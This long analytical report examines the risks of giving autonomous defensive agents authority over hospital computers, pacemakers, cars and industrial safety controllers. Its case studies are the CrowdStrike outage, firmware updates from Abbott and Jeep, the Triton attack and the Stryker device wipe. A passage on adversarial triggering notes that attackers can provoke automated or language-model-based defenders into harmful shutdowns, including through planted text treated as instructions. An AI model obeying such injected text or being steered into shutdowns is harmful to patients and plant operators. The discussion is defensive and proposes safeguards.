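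The team ran two kinds of scan. Every three hours, it probed each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. It recorded a disruption when the count differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, it also contacted the organisations' FHIR endpoints, the online connections that record systems use to exchange data with other software. If an endpoint did not respond, the team counted it as down until it did.

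Of 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34.0%) had a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the endpoint scans alone identified 206, and both methods identified the other 93. The team found 1,098 disrupted services across these hospitals. Four researchers then tried to work out what each service did by visiting its web address, searching for related pages and reading the page's code.

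They classed 239 services (21.8%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans and health records. Another 169 (15.4%) supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 (5.3%) supported research. The rest, more than half of the total, were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify.

Tully and colleagues use "patient-facing" broadly, covering websites with information for expectant mothers as well as fetal monitors and cardiac telemetry, which transmits heart readings to staff. An afternoon's outage is a nuisance on a website but could be dangerous on a fetal monitor during labour. The figure of 239 therefore can't be used as a count of failed medical devices.

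In the address scans, 321 outages (58.1%) ended within six hours and 43 (7.8%) lasted more than 48 hours. The paper calls these services, but they are probably hospitals, because the percentages only work as shares of the 553 hospitals that the address scans identified. In the endpoint scans, 52 organisations representing 299 hospitals stopped responding, for a median of 5.1 hours. Because that is roughly two rounds of scanning, an outage recorded as 5.1 hours could have lasted anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 hours.

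In the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), issued on the day of the outage, some hospitals reported little or no effect, while others had trouble with medical technology and had to delay, divert or cancel procedures. Some local emergency call centres were also down. The San Diego team did not measure whether patients were harmed.

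### What the scans can support

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review. It complained that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals, and had ignored an unrelated Azure outage at about the same time. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports that the company also objected that a failed response may not mean a system was down.

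CrowdStrike is right about the Azure outage. Microsoft's *Azure Incident Retrospective* (2024) dates a storage incident affecting several services in its Central US region to 18 and 19 July. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's Central US Azure Outage* attributes the incident to a failed configuration update and calls it unrelated to CrowdStrike. A hospital system that depended on Azure in that region could have failed then even if it ran no CrowdStrike software. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are worse at measuring cloud-hosted services. This probably limits how many such failures they counted, but it doesn't make it possible to separate the two causes.

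The endpoint scans are still strong evidence that something exceptional happened. They recorded an average of 6.0 failures a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 on the day itself and 10.5 a day afterwards. Ordinary failures would account for only about 5% of the 128. An outage in one Azure region might explain some of the rest, but the timing and the hospitals' own reports make CrowdStrike's update the most likely explanation for many of them.

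The address scans are harder to interpret because the paper gives no comparable figures for an ordinary day. If a hospital's counts follow a bell curve, about 2% fall two standard deviations or more below average by chance. A single round of scanning across 2,232 hospitals would then show around 50 apparent disruptions even if nothing was wrong. Real counts may vary differently, so 50 is only an illustration, but some of the 460 hospitals found by these scans alone could well be false alarms.

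An undercount is just as plausible. The scans missed computers behind hospital firewalls, which may include many bedside machines, and the study left out hospitals that did not use Epic. So 759 is neither a reliable count of the hospitals that the update disrupted nor an upper limit. A better test would compare hospitals that ran Falcon with similar hospitals that did not. CrowdStrike is well placed to help because it knows who its customers are and which sensors went offline.

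### A crash without a misjudgement

The outage provides no information about how often an autonomous defensive agent would misjudge an attack, or how easily someone could trick it. The interpreter crashed while comparing an event with a rule, before it reached any verdict, and CrowdStrike states that these rules are separate from the sensor's AI models. No attacker was involved, and according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), an outside review confirmed that attackers could not exploit the bug.

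The update is good evidence of how much damage one defender can do when it has deep privileges on millions of machines and changes them all at once. A single wrong number crashed computers at otherwise unrelated hospitals, airlines and ports on the same day, because they all ran the same sensor.

The case also complicates the ranking of responses from alerts up to new firmware. A customer who had allowed the sensor only to report suspicious activity would probably have had the same crash, because the interpreter had to evaluate the rule before the sensor could report or block anything. Limiting what a defensive agent may do is not enough if its software runs where any bug can stop the machine. Owners of equipment that is unsafe to switch off need to consider what happens if the agent itself fails.

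### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike fixed this particular fault quickly. By 27 July 2024 it had added a check against reading past the end of the list and another that compares the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code. It also changed its tests so that every field gets a real pattern as well as a wildcard, and it hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

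Staged release is a larger version of the trial that would have caught McAfee's error, and it is more useful against faults that nobody has thought of. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger groups of machines, or "rings". After each step it waits, gathers data on how the machines are running, and withdraws the rules if something goes wrong. If it had first sent the July file to one in a thousand of the 8.5 million machines, about 8,500 would have crashed. That would still have disrupted their owners, but the repairs would have been manageable. The monitoring has to treat a machine that stops reporting as a possible failure, since a crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed.

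The drawback, as with antivirus signatures, is that the machines that wait are protected later. In this case an hour's wait would probably have been enough, because the crashes came so soon. A fault that appears only at the end of the month, or only during surgery, would require a much longer wait.

Rare faults also need large test groups. If a fault appears on a fraction q of machines and the first group contains n machines chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

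1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a test group of 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But a test group of office laptops, however large, will never reveal a fault that affects only the computer attached to one model of ventilator. Including some of those computers in the group solves this but exposes them to the risk first, so a hospital would want to test on spare machines with no patient attached.

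CrowdStrike has also given customers more control over where and when new rules arrive. A hospital can let its office computers take them immediately and hold them back from computers used in operating theatres. This is an improvement if someone at the hospital knows which computers those are. Microsoft's programme for security vendors now requires safe deployment practices, according to WindowsMode's *Windows Resiliency Initiative*, which makes staged release less dependent on each company's goodwill.

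Hospitals can also prepare for the next failure, whoever causes it. A big part of that preparation is updating the procedures for downtime, when clinicians keep records on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

### Moving out of the kernel

The larger engineering change is to let security products work without running so much of their own code in the kernel. Microsoft discussed this with security companies in September 2024. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial for the following month. Microsoft made the resulting Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. With it, Windows reports events such as file changes and program starts to a security product running in user mode, and the product can tell Windows to block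 them. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running.

Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release theirs before the end of 2026 and CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027. The others were due by the middle of that year. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the move is only partial. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that some of Falcon will stay in the kernel.

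CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that Microsoft also planned a general release of quick machine recovery, a feature for repairing computers that cannot start, with controls for administrators. If it works at scale, technicians should have to visit far fewer machines after a similar failure.

The new platform is for Windows 11, so much of the equipment in factories and hospitals will not benefit soon. Many industrial computers run much older systems. Even on a new machine, a user-mode product can block the wrong program. The platform includes recovery mechanisms for a protection rule that causes trouble while Windows is starting. But if a rule wrongly blocks the program that displays a patient's heart rate, Windows may start normally, and there would be no crash to trigger a recovery.

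## Updating pacemakers and cars already in use

When CrowdStrike's update crashed a hospital's computers, staff could keep records on paper until a technician arrived. A person with a pacemaker, or a driver on a fast road, has no such fallback if new firmware fails. Manufacturers still have to update the software in pacemakers and cars, and two such updates, in 2017 and 2025, had very different results. People made the decisions in both cases, but a defensive agent with authority to replace firmware would perform the same operation.

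### A flaw in 465,000 pacemakers

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or stops. Many contain a radio, so a clinician can change the settings without surgery and a transmitter in the patient's home can report on the device. The security company MedSec found weaknesses in the radio link of pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described them in general terms in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). A highly skilled attacker close to the patient could get past the check on who was sending commands and change the pacing, or could run down the battery.

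About 465,000 patients in the United States had one of these pacemakers, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reports another 280,000 elsewhere. There were no known attacks on any of them.

On 23 August 2017, the FDA approved new Abbott firmware that required any device communicating with the pacemaker to prove it was authorised. According to the FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, patients had to visit a clinician in person to get the update. Installation took about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats per minute. It then returned to the patient's own settings.

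The home transmitter had also needed a security patch, which downloaded automatically without involving the patient (Zeitler and Kramer, 2021, *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*). It makes sense to treat the transmitter differently, because a pacemaker keeps pacing if the transmitter breaks.

### Fourteen failures against no known attacks

St. Jude had updated firmware before, so the FDA could tell doctors how often those updates had gone wrong. The numbers below are those rates applied to all 465,000 US devices.

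| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 |
| All function lost | 0.003% | 14 |

The most common malfunction is the mildest, since it leaves the patient's pacemaker as it was, with the flaw unfixed. If settings are lost, a clinician can re-enter them from a printout, which the FDA advised making before the update. The serious problem is the estimated 14 devices that would stop working, though that number is uncertain because a rate as low as 0.003% is probably based on very few failures.

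Fourteen expected failures against no known attacks might look like a case for leaving the pacemakers alone. But the update protects against future attacks, so the comparison should be with those. Let q be the chance that, without the update, somebody successfully attacks a given patient's pacemaker during the rest of its life, and let r be the chance that the update destroys it. The update is worth installing when

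q > r × L_fail / L_attack

where L_fail and L_attack are the harm from a failed update and from an attack. If the two are equal, q has to exceed 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If the failure happens in a clinic with temporary pacing equipment ready, it might do only a tenth of the harm of an attack at home, and the threshold drops to 1 in 330,000. (The tenth is an illustration.) Nobody can estimate q that finely. It is presumably tiny for most people, since the attacker has to be near each victim, and larger for a prominent politician.

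This is partly why the FDA told doctors and patients to decide case by case whether to install the update. They were to do so at the next regular visit, considering how much the patient depended on pacing, the device's age and the patient's preference. An old pacemaker has less time left for the update to help, and its replacement would come with the new firmware. For patients who depended on pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update at a facility with temporary pacing and a spare pacemaker available. It advised against surgery to replace working devices.

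Stephanie Domas, a security engineer at the research institute Battelle, said in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that this was really the first time doctors had to decide whether to fix a cyber threat when the fix posed a safety risk.

### How the pacemaker update went

Eight months later, Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018), a letter to doctors, reported no serious adverse events. About 0.62% of devices had an incomplete update, nearly four times the 0.161% that doctors had been expecting. These devices stayed in backup mode until Abbott's technical staff stepped in, and all of them then either completed the update or went back to the old firmware. Another 0.14% of patients complained of discomfort while in backup mode. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) reports that the FDA expected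 incomplete updates to become rarer with new software for the programmer, the machine clinicians use to adjust pacemakers.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how often the update destroys a pacemaker. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.003% would take about 100,000 updates without such a failure. Abbott's letter does not give the number of updates, and the company had earlier declined to tell Fox Business. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The other 75% left with the flaw still in place, which mattered little only because nobody was attacking pacemakers.

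If an agent had instead sent the firmware to all 465,000 patients at home, the 0.62% rate Abbott reported would have left about 2,900 people stuck in backup mode, some of them asleep or driving. Perhaps 14 would have had no working pacemaker. The real numbers could well have been higher, since clinicians supervised the updates Abbott counted.

Backup modes are also meant to be brief. Some Boston Scientific pacemakers entered their safety mode permanently and could no longer regulate the heart properly. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* links this fault to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. A new software update addresses the fault and corrects two "unintended behaviors" connected with the previous update.

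Abbott's 2018 letter also covered new firmware for implanted defibrillators, which deliver a shock when the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm. For about three minutes during the update, the device ran in a backup mode that could pace the heart but not shock it. Pacing also paused for one to three seconds at the start. The clinician had to hold a wand over the device throughout, keep an external defibrillator within reach, and then check that the shock function was back on.

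Some older defibrillators could not accept the firmware. Doctors could permanently switch off their radios, which amounts to a quarantine. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* calls this inadvisable for most patients because it ends radio monitoring from home. Studies that Abbott cites found lower mortality among monitored patients, although they relied on existing records and had limitations. So even disconnecting an implant from the network may lead to some patients' deaths.

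### A Friday update for the Jeep

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent a software update over the air to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners had to accept it by pressing a pop-up message, according to Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The update was for the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks and exchanges data with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The link between the module and the processor supports features such as starting the car from an app, according to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*.

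In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that communication between the two could be incomplete after the update, which could make the hybrid processor reset. It said a reset on the road could cut the drive power without warning.

The update seemed to install properly, but the failure appeared later, while people were driving, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Software Update Bricks Some Jeep 4xe Hybrids Over the Weekend*. One owner told Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers*, that her car shut off five times within two blocks. In The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles, leaves owners stranded*, another owner, Stephen Gutowski, said he accepted the update at home on Friday night "without really thinking about it". By morning he had read about the problem on Facebook,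 so he tried the car in a parking lot first. After about half a mile, it lost power and would not go back into drive.

Jeep cancelled the update and on Saturday evening began sending out the previous version. The rollback installed without a pop-up, but the car had to be on, with good mobile coverage, for at least ten minutes. On Sunday, Gutowski ran his car for fifteen minutes and restarted it twice, and it then drove normally. Jeep could repair cars remotely because its faulty software, unlike CrowdStrike's, left the network connection working.

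Much confusion remained after the rollback. Jeep told owners who had not installed the update to keep putting it off, but Hurd reports that nobody could tell from the car's screen which version it had, because the displayed version number did not change. Some cars had already been towed to dealers, and according to Bell, at least a few dealers did not know the update was to blame.

On Tuesday 14 October the regulator called the manufacturer, FCA US, part of Stellantis, to report more than 200 complaints. FCA US opened its safety investigation that day, three days after the rollback began. By the next day it had found 111 customer-assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might concern the fault. It knew of no accidents or injuries, and Stellantis said the same publicly.

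FCA US reported the recall of 24,238 US cars on 17 October, and The Autopian gives an estimate of 1,707 more in Canada. The company said 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, which means that all of them could lose power, but nobody has published how many did. The 200 complaints equal about 0.8% of the US cars, and many owners probably never complained to the regulator. The company was still working on a permanent fix when it mailed interim letters on 20 November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

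Staged release would probably have helped here, since a few hundred cars driven on Saturday morning should have been enough to reveal the fault.

### What a remote agent could reproduce

The Jeep update failed even though owners had consented to it and at least some of the cars were parked at home during the installation. The pacemakers were in use throughout their update.

| Condition | Abbott pacemaker | Jeep | Could a remote agent provide it? |
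|---|---|---|---|
| Idle moment | No, but a planned visit | Yes, for at least some cars | Sometimes |
| Fallback mode | Backup pacing | None that reliably kept the car moving | Only if the maker built one |
| Skilled person present | Yes | No | No, it has to wait for one |
| Consent | After discussing the risks | A pop-up | Yes |
| Working test before use | Yes | Only if the owner thought of it | Partly |

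Consent is the easiest of these for an agent to obtain but, on this evidence, it protects people the least. The pacemaker patients' consent was worth more because a doctor could give them failure rates and discuss their own condition. Even then, it is hard to know how people interpret the information. Thompson, Sweet and colleagues ran the experiment in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, with 2,666 participants, because it was unclear how patients weigh abstract cyber risks against concrete medical benefits.

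An agent can find an idle moment to update a machine if the machine reliably reports whether it is in use. A car can detect when it is in park. An infusion pump may detect that it is running, but the agent might need a nurse to confirm that a stopped pump is not about to start again. A pacemaker has no idle moment. An attacker chooses when to attack, so an agent that waits for an idle moment gives up some of the speed that justified its authority.

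The fallback mode did the most to make the pacemaker update safe, but an agent can't add one remotely. It must already be in the device and be separate enough from the new firmware to keep working if the installation fails. An agent could at least check for a fallback mode and refuse to reflash any machine without one.

A remote agent also cannot guarantee, as a clinic visit does, that someone who can treat the patient is in the room. At the clinic, the wand is a physical check on this, because the installation stops without it. An agent could require a similar confirmation, such as a nurse holding down a button on the machine. This would be feasible in a hospital, where a US programme is already working on autonomous patching, but much less so for a pump at somebody's home.

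Updates can be hard to test after installation. An agent can read back the firmware version and settings, which are among the things a clinician checks after updating the pacemaker. Every faulty Jeep might have passed the same check, because the software had installed as intended and the fault appeared only when the car was moving.

If the test fails, the agent needs to roll back to the old software. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, notes that this was safe for the Jeep update because the new version had not patched anything critical. Rolling back a security patch, however, restores the flaw. During an attack, the agent then has to choose between firmware that doesn't work and firmware that the attacker can use.

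Giving the agent less authority would avoid some of these problems. It could block hostile traffic immediately where the machine can safely do without the connection, and download the new firmware, but leave someone on site to install it and test the machine before anyone depends on it. In the Jeep case, every owner would have done what Gutowski did because of a Facebook post, and driven round a parking lot first.

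## Triton and the risk that an attacker triggers the shutdown

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached the emergency shutdown controllers at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, and the plant stopped twice that summer. The case did not involve AI, but the controllers could already stop dangerous equipment without human approval, which is the authority people now propose giving to defensive agents.

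### Controllers that don't wait for permission

A refinery's control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state if something goes badly wrong. According to NIST, it typically consists of sensors, a controller that compares their readings with preset limits, and devices such as valves that act when a reading crosses a limit. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, for example, the system might cut the fuel to the burner heating it. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip.

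The Saudi plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. E&E News, an energy news service that obtained non-public documents about the case, compares them to a household circuit breaker. If enough of the devices detect a problem, they stop the process without waiting for a person.

Requiring agreement makes a needless trip much less likely. Suppose three sensors measure the same pressure, any two can trip the plant, and each has a 1% chance of giving a false high reading on a given day. The chance that at least two do so is

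3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. If each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real rise in pressure, the chance that too few notice it is 0.03% as well. (The 1% is an illustration, and the sensors have to fail independently.) But voting does nothing against an attacker who alters the controller that counts the votes.

Engineers used to protect the safety system from intruders by keeping it off every network. NIST notes that some modern safety systems are connected to the ordinary control system so they can pass information to it. This is useful to operators, but it can also give an intruder a way into the safety system.

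Industry has long trusted machines to stop a plant on their own, which is a real but narrow precedent for defensive agents. A safety controller compares physical measurements with fixed limits, and its only drastic action is to move one plant into a state that engineers have already judged safe. A defensive agent has to infer hostile intent from computer activity, and may lack information about what the physical machine is doing.

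### Two trips in one summer

In June 2017, a Triconex controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Everything else seemed to be working normally. Schneider Electric tested the controller and found nothing wrong, and the plant restarted.

The attackers still had access to the plant's systems after the June shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the later investigation, said they ran their programs several more times before the next shutdown. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis called the June investigation "insufficient" and said Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure.

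Schneider disputed this. It said the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had cleared their memory. The laboratory could check only whether the parts worked, and they did. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant. Schneider had a reputation to protect, and Gutmanis was about to join Dragos, an industrial security company, so neither was disinterested. In both accounts, though, people looked for a broken part in June, not an intruder.

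A defensive agent that switches off or reflashes a suspicious device may also clear its memory, destroying the evidence of what happened to it. A rollback will not recover that evidence.

More safety controllers tripped at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, according to E&E News. (Dark Reading gives 7 August, but E&E News mentions a weekend shift, and 4 August was a Friday, when the Saudi weekend begins.) Control room operators again saw nothing unusual on their screens or out in the plant. Engineers searched more widely this time and noticed unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's own computers. Investigators then found the malware now known as Triton or Trisis.

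Gutmanis said Triton had infected six safety controllers, although early reports had mentioned only one. The controllers were used to manage burners, among other things, and at worst the attack could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide. According to E&E News, the attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, so a different setting on the devices could have kept them out.

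According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. They could then have damaged the refinery and injured people nearby. Instead, Triton caused a fault, and the safety systems shut the refinery down.

The attackers probably caused the shutdowns by mistake, as Gutmanis and the sources who spoke to E&E News believed. Wylie supports this view in *TRISIS Takeaways*, an analysis for Dragos, arguing that a shutdown was unlikely to be the only goal because attackers with that much access could have caused one by simpler means. But that access also meant they could have stopped the plant whenever they liked.

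### The institute in Moscow

Petro Rabigh hired the American security company FireEye. In October 2018, FireEye publicly linked the intrusion, with "high confidence", to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state institute in Moscow. FireEye said it had no specific evidence of whether the institute had developed Triton.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020 for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government (OFAC, 2020). The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022) states without qualification that the institute developed Triton, but does not set out the evidence.

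In June 2021 a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March 2022. The charges are conspiracy and attempt to damage an energy facility, which carry up to 20 years each, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. The indictment alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. A week after the announcement, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders.

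The indictment, which the Department of Justice notes is only an allegation, supports Gutmanis on one important point: it attributes both shutdowns to Triton. Given what Schneider said about the controller's memory, the evidence about the June shutdown presumably came from somewhere else.

### A safe stop that lasted a week

The August shutdown was the right response, though apparently it wasn't caused by dangerous pressure or temperature. The Treasury says several controllers had entered a "failed state", and a plant shouldn't run without a working safety system. Industrial accidents can be deadly, as in 2005, when an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people.

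But the shutdown was expensive. E&E News reports that the plant was down for more than a week, and Gutmanis said that each affected unit lost at least a full week. The company's sales were more than $9 billion a year, or about $170 million a week. The loss was probably well below that, because only part of the complex tripped and some sales may have been delayed rather than lost.

The delay probably came more from uncertainty about the intrusion than from restarting the equipment. Investigators considered the whole organisation compromised and couldn't at first rule out an insider. They also worried that the intruders had left hidden programs that would go off if the intruders lost their connection. By the time the security team changed passwords and added a second login step, the intruders had already found a way round that step. Until somebody had established which systems to trust, a restart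 might have put people in danger.

Petro Rabigh might have avoided the August trip by treating the June one as a possible attack. But most unexplained trips are presumably ordinary faults, and searching for intruders each time would keep the plant down for longer. A reasonable compromise would be to copy the controllers' memory and the network records before anyone removes a part, and to keep looking if tests find no fault, which Petro Rabigh should have done in June instead of restarting.

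### Provoking a defence on purpose

Triton was a defender compromise, because the intruders gained control of the protective equipment. Adversarial triggering needs less access, since the attacker only has to cause the defence to shut the machine down.

The alarm may even be correct. If an attacker does something hostile to provoke a shutdown, the detector has correctly detected an attack, and a more accurate detector would raise the same alarm. The decision threshold worked out earlier doesn't help much either, because it assumes that acting reduces the harm, and in this case the shutdown is the harm.

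Security engineers have known about this problem since at least 2001, when NIST published *Intrusion Detection Systems*. It explained that an automatic defence blocks the network address an attack appears to come from, because it typically can't block a particular person, and that attackers routinely falsify addresses. NIST advised against striking back at an apparent attacker, citing the danger to innocent users, but automatic blocking can also hit the wrong party.

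People who ran these systems had already recognised this risk. *Re: Automated IDS response* (Andy, 2000), a post on a mailing list for firewall specialists, pointed out that an attacker could impersonate a company's customers or partners to try to make the company's own defence cut them off. Partly for this reason, Spitzner, in *Automated IDS response*, preferred automatic alerts to automatic responses, and admitted to once causing an outage with a misconfigured firewall. These posts are informal, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority.

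NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which is still in force, lists blocking all access to the computer under attack as one possible response. Losing access may be acceptable for a website, but if a physical machine needs its connection to work safely, the block could do what the attacker wanted.

The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes several other problems that make a shutdown easier to trigger. Many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. This is reasonable when a person checks each alarm, but it makes a defence that acts by itself easier to trigger. Attackers may also be able to identify which product an organisation uses by observing how it responds. And they can set off a flood of alerts to hide a real attack, so a triggered shutdown could be a distraction as well as the goal.

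Software that identifies files has a similar weakness, because an attacker who could cause a misidentification like McAfee's would get the same result. Unlike a safety controller that only compares a pressure with a limit, an agent built on a language model may also treat text written by an attacker as an instruction.

There is no well-known public case of an attacker getting an AI defender to stop a physical machine. Triton doesn't count, since its controllers used fixed rules and the attackers apparently didn't want the shutdown. The wiping of devices at the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026 doesn't count either, since the attackers took over a management system. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few AI defenders have had the authority to stop a machine, and an owner might well mistake a shutdown caused by an attacker for a fault, as people did at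 Petro Rabigh in June 2017.

### Making a trigger harder to pull

One countermeasure is to require confirmation from a separately wired physical sensor before the agent stops anything. An attacker who can forge network activity would then also have to change the reading on a thermometer or pressure gauge, which may require someone on site.

Before the August trip, the Triton intruders had altered the safety controllers while the process itself looked normal. An agent that waited for an abnormal temperature or pressure would not have responded to this dangerous intrusion. Requiring physical confirmation therefore makes sense before stopping the process, but not before a milder action such as cutting off remote access.

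Owners can also limit how many machines an agent may stop. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 networked pumps and lets its agent take five an hour out of service, and staff need three hours to notice a problem and switch the agent off. An attacker who keeps triggering the agent can stop 15 pumps instead of all 1,000. But if a real worm infects 100 pumps an hour, 300 will be infected after three hours, and the agent will have taken only 15 of them out of service. An attacker could also use up the limit with decoys before starting the real attack.

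A rule that only counts machines ignores differences in their importance. Five pumps in a storeroom matter less than one beside a patient, and at Petro Rabigh the failure of a few controllers stopped large parts of the site. A better rule would also protect functions, for instance by forbidding the agent to stop a machine and its backup at the same time. Someone would then have to keep an up-to-date record of which machine backs up which.

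Making reversible actions the default limits the damage from a single mistake. NIST's guide includes some mild responses, such as limiting the bandwidth available to suspicious traffic. At a plant like Petro Rabigh, an agent could disconnect the safety controllers from the other networks and leave them running. If the safety system can work alone, as older ones did, the plant keeps its protection. But this would not repair any controllers that the attackers had already altered, and operators might lose information they rely on.

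An attacker can also trigger a reversible action repeatedly. If each false alarm blocks a machine's connection for ten minutes, six an hour can keep it disconnected continuously. The agent could call a person after the second block and stop acting on that kind of alarm, but then an attacker could disable the defence by triggering two false alarms.

Some intrusion prevention products have a simulation mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it. NIST's guide recommends using this mode to find and correct false positives before turning the blocking on. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing anywhere, although the machines get no automatic protection in the meantime. But a month without false alarms in simulation mode is little evidence that an attacker couldn't trigger the defence deliberately, because attackers have no reason to provoke a defence that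 can't yet stop anything. The owner would have to hire people to try to trigger it.

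## The wiping of Stryker's devices in March 2026

In March 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American company that makes hospital beds, defibrillators, joint implants and surgical robots. They used defender compromise, which means they controlled a defence and did not need to trick it. A different group, the Triton intruders, had earlier gained the same kind of access to a handful of safety controllers.

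### An order to erase

Stryker managed its employees' computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets administrators install software, enforce security settings and control devices anywhere in the world from a web console. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 11 March, the day of the attack, that the attackers had apparently used Intune to send a "remote wipe" command to every connected device.

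That report relied on one unnamed source, but later evidence supports it. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites another source, who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest privileges, and sent the commands between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC (1 to 4 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan). A week later, CISA (2026) issued an alert about attacks that misuse legitimate device-management software, with Stryker as the example. Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to the alert.

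Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. An employee there told the Irish Examiner that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's data too.

A group calling itself Handala claimed the attack and described it as retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The security company Palo Alto Networks considers Handala one of several personas used by a hacking group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites, two of them in Handala's name, and said the ministry had used them. The announcement is less specific about who sent the wipe commands.

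### Why malware scanners had little to find

Remote wipe is itself a security measure. According to AdminDroid, a software vendor, companies need it when someone loses a device or leaves the company. It has to work without the consent of whoever is holding the device, since that person may be a thief.

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, but the wipe did not need one. The command came through Microsoft's genuine service from an account with permission to send it, and the devices erased themselves with a built-in function. Security specialists call this "living off the land", a term the law firm Mishcon de Reya applies to the Stryker attack.

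For the first several days Stryker said it had found no malware. It corrected this on 23 March in its *Customer Updates* (2026), which explain that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity. The file could not spread, but a scanner that recognised it might have exposed the intruders before they wiped anything. The Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack", but by Stryker's account the file was for concealment, and the reporting on Intune explains the wiping without the file.

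The rate of wipe commands was a better warning sign than the file. Krebs on Security reports that Stryker has 56,000 employees. If a tenth of them leave each year and the company wipes one device for each, it would wipe about 22 devices per working day. BleepingComputer's source said nearly 80,000 were wiped in three hours that morning, or about seven a second. An alarm on the rate would have caught this within a minute, although someone would still have had to respond to it in the middle of the night.

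### 200,000, 80,000 or 40,000

Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 servers, computers and mobile devices and to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive, Kevin Lobo, mentions 40,000 laptops and an unspecified number of phones.

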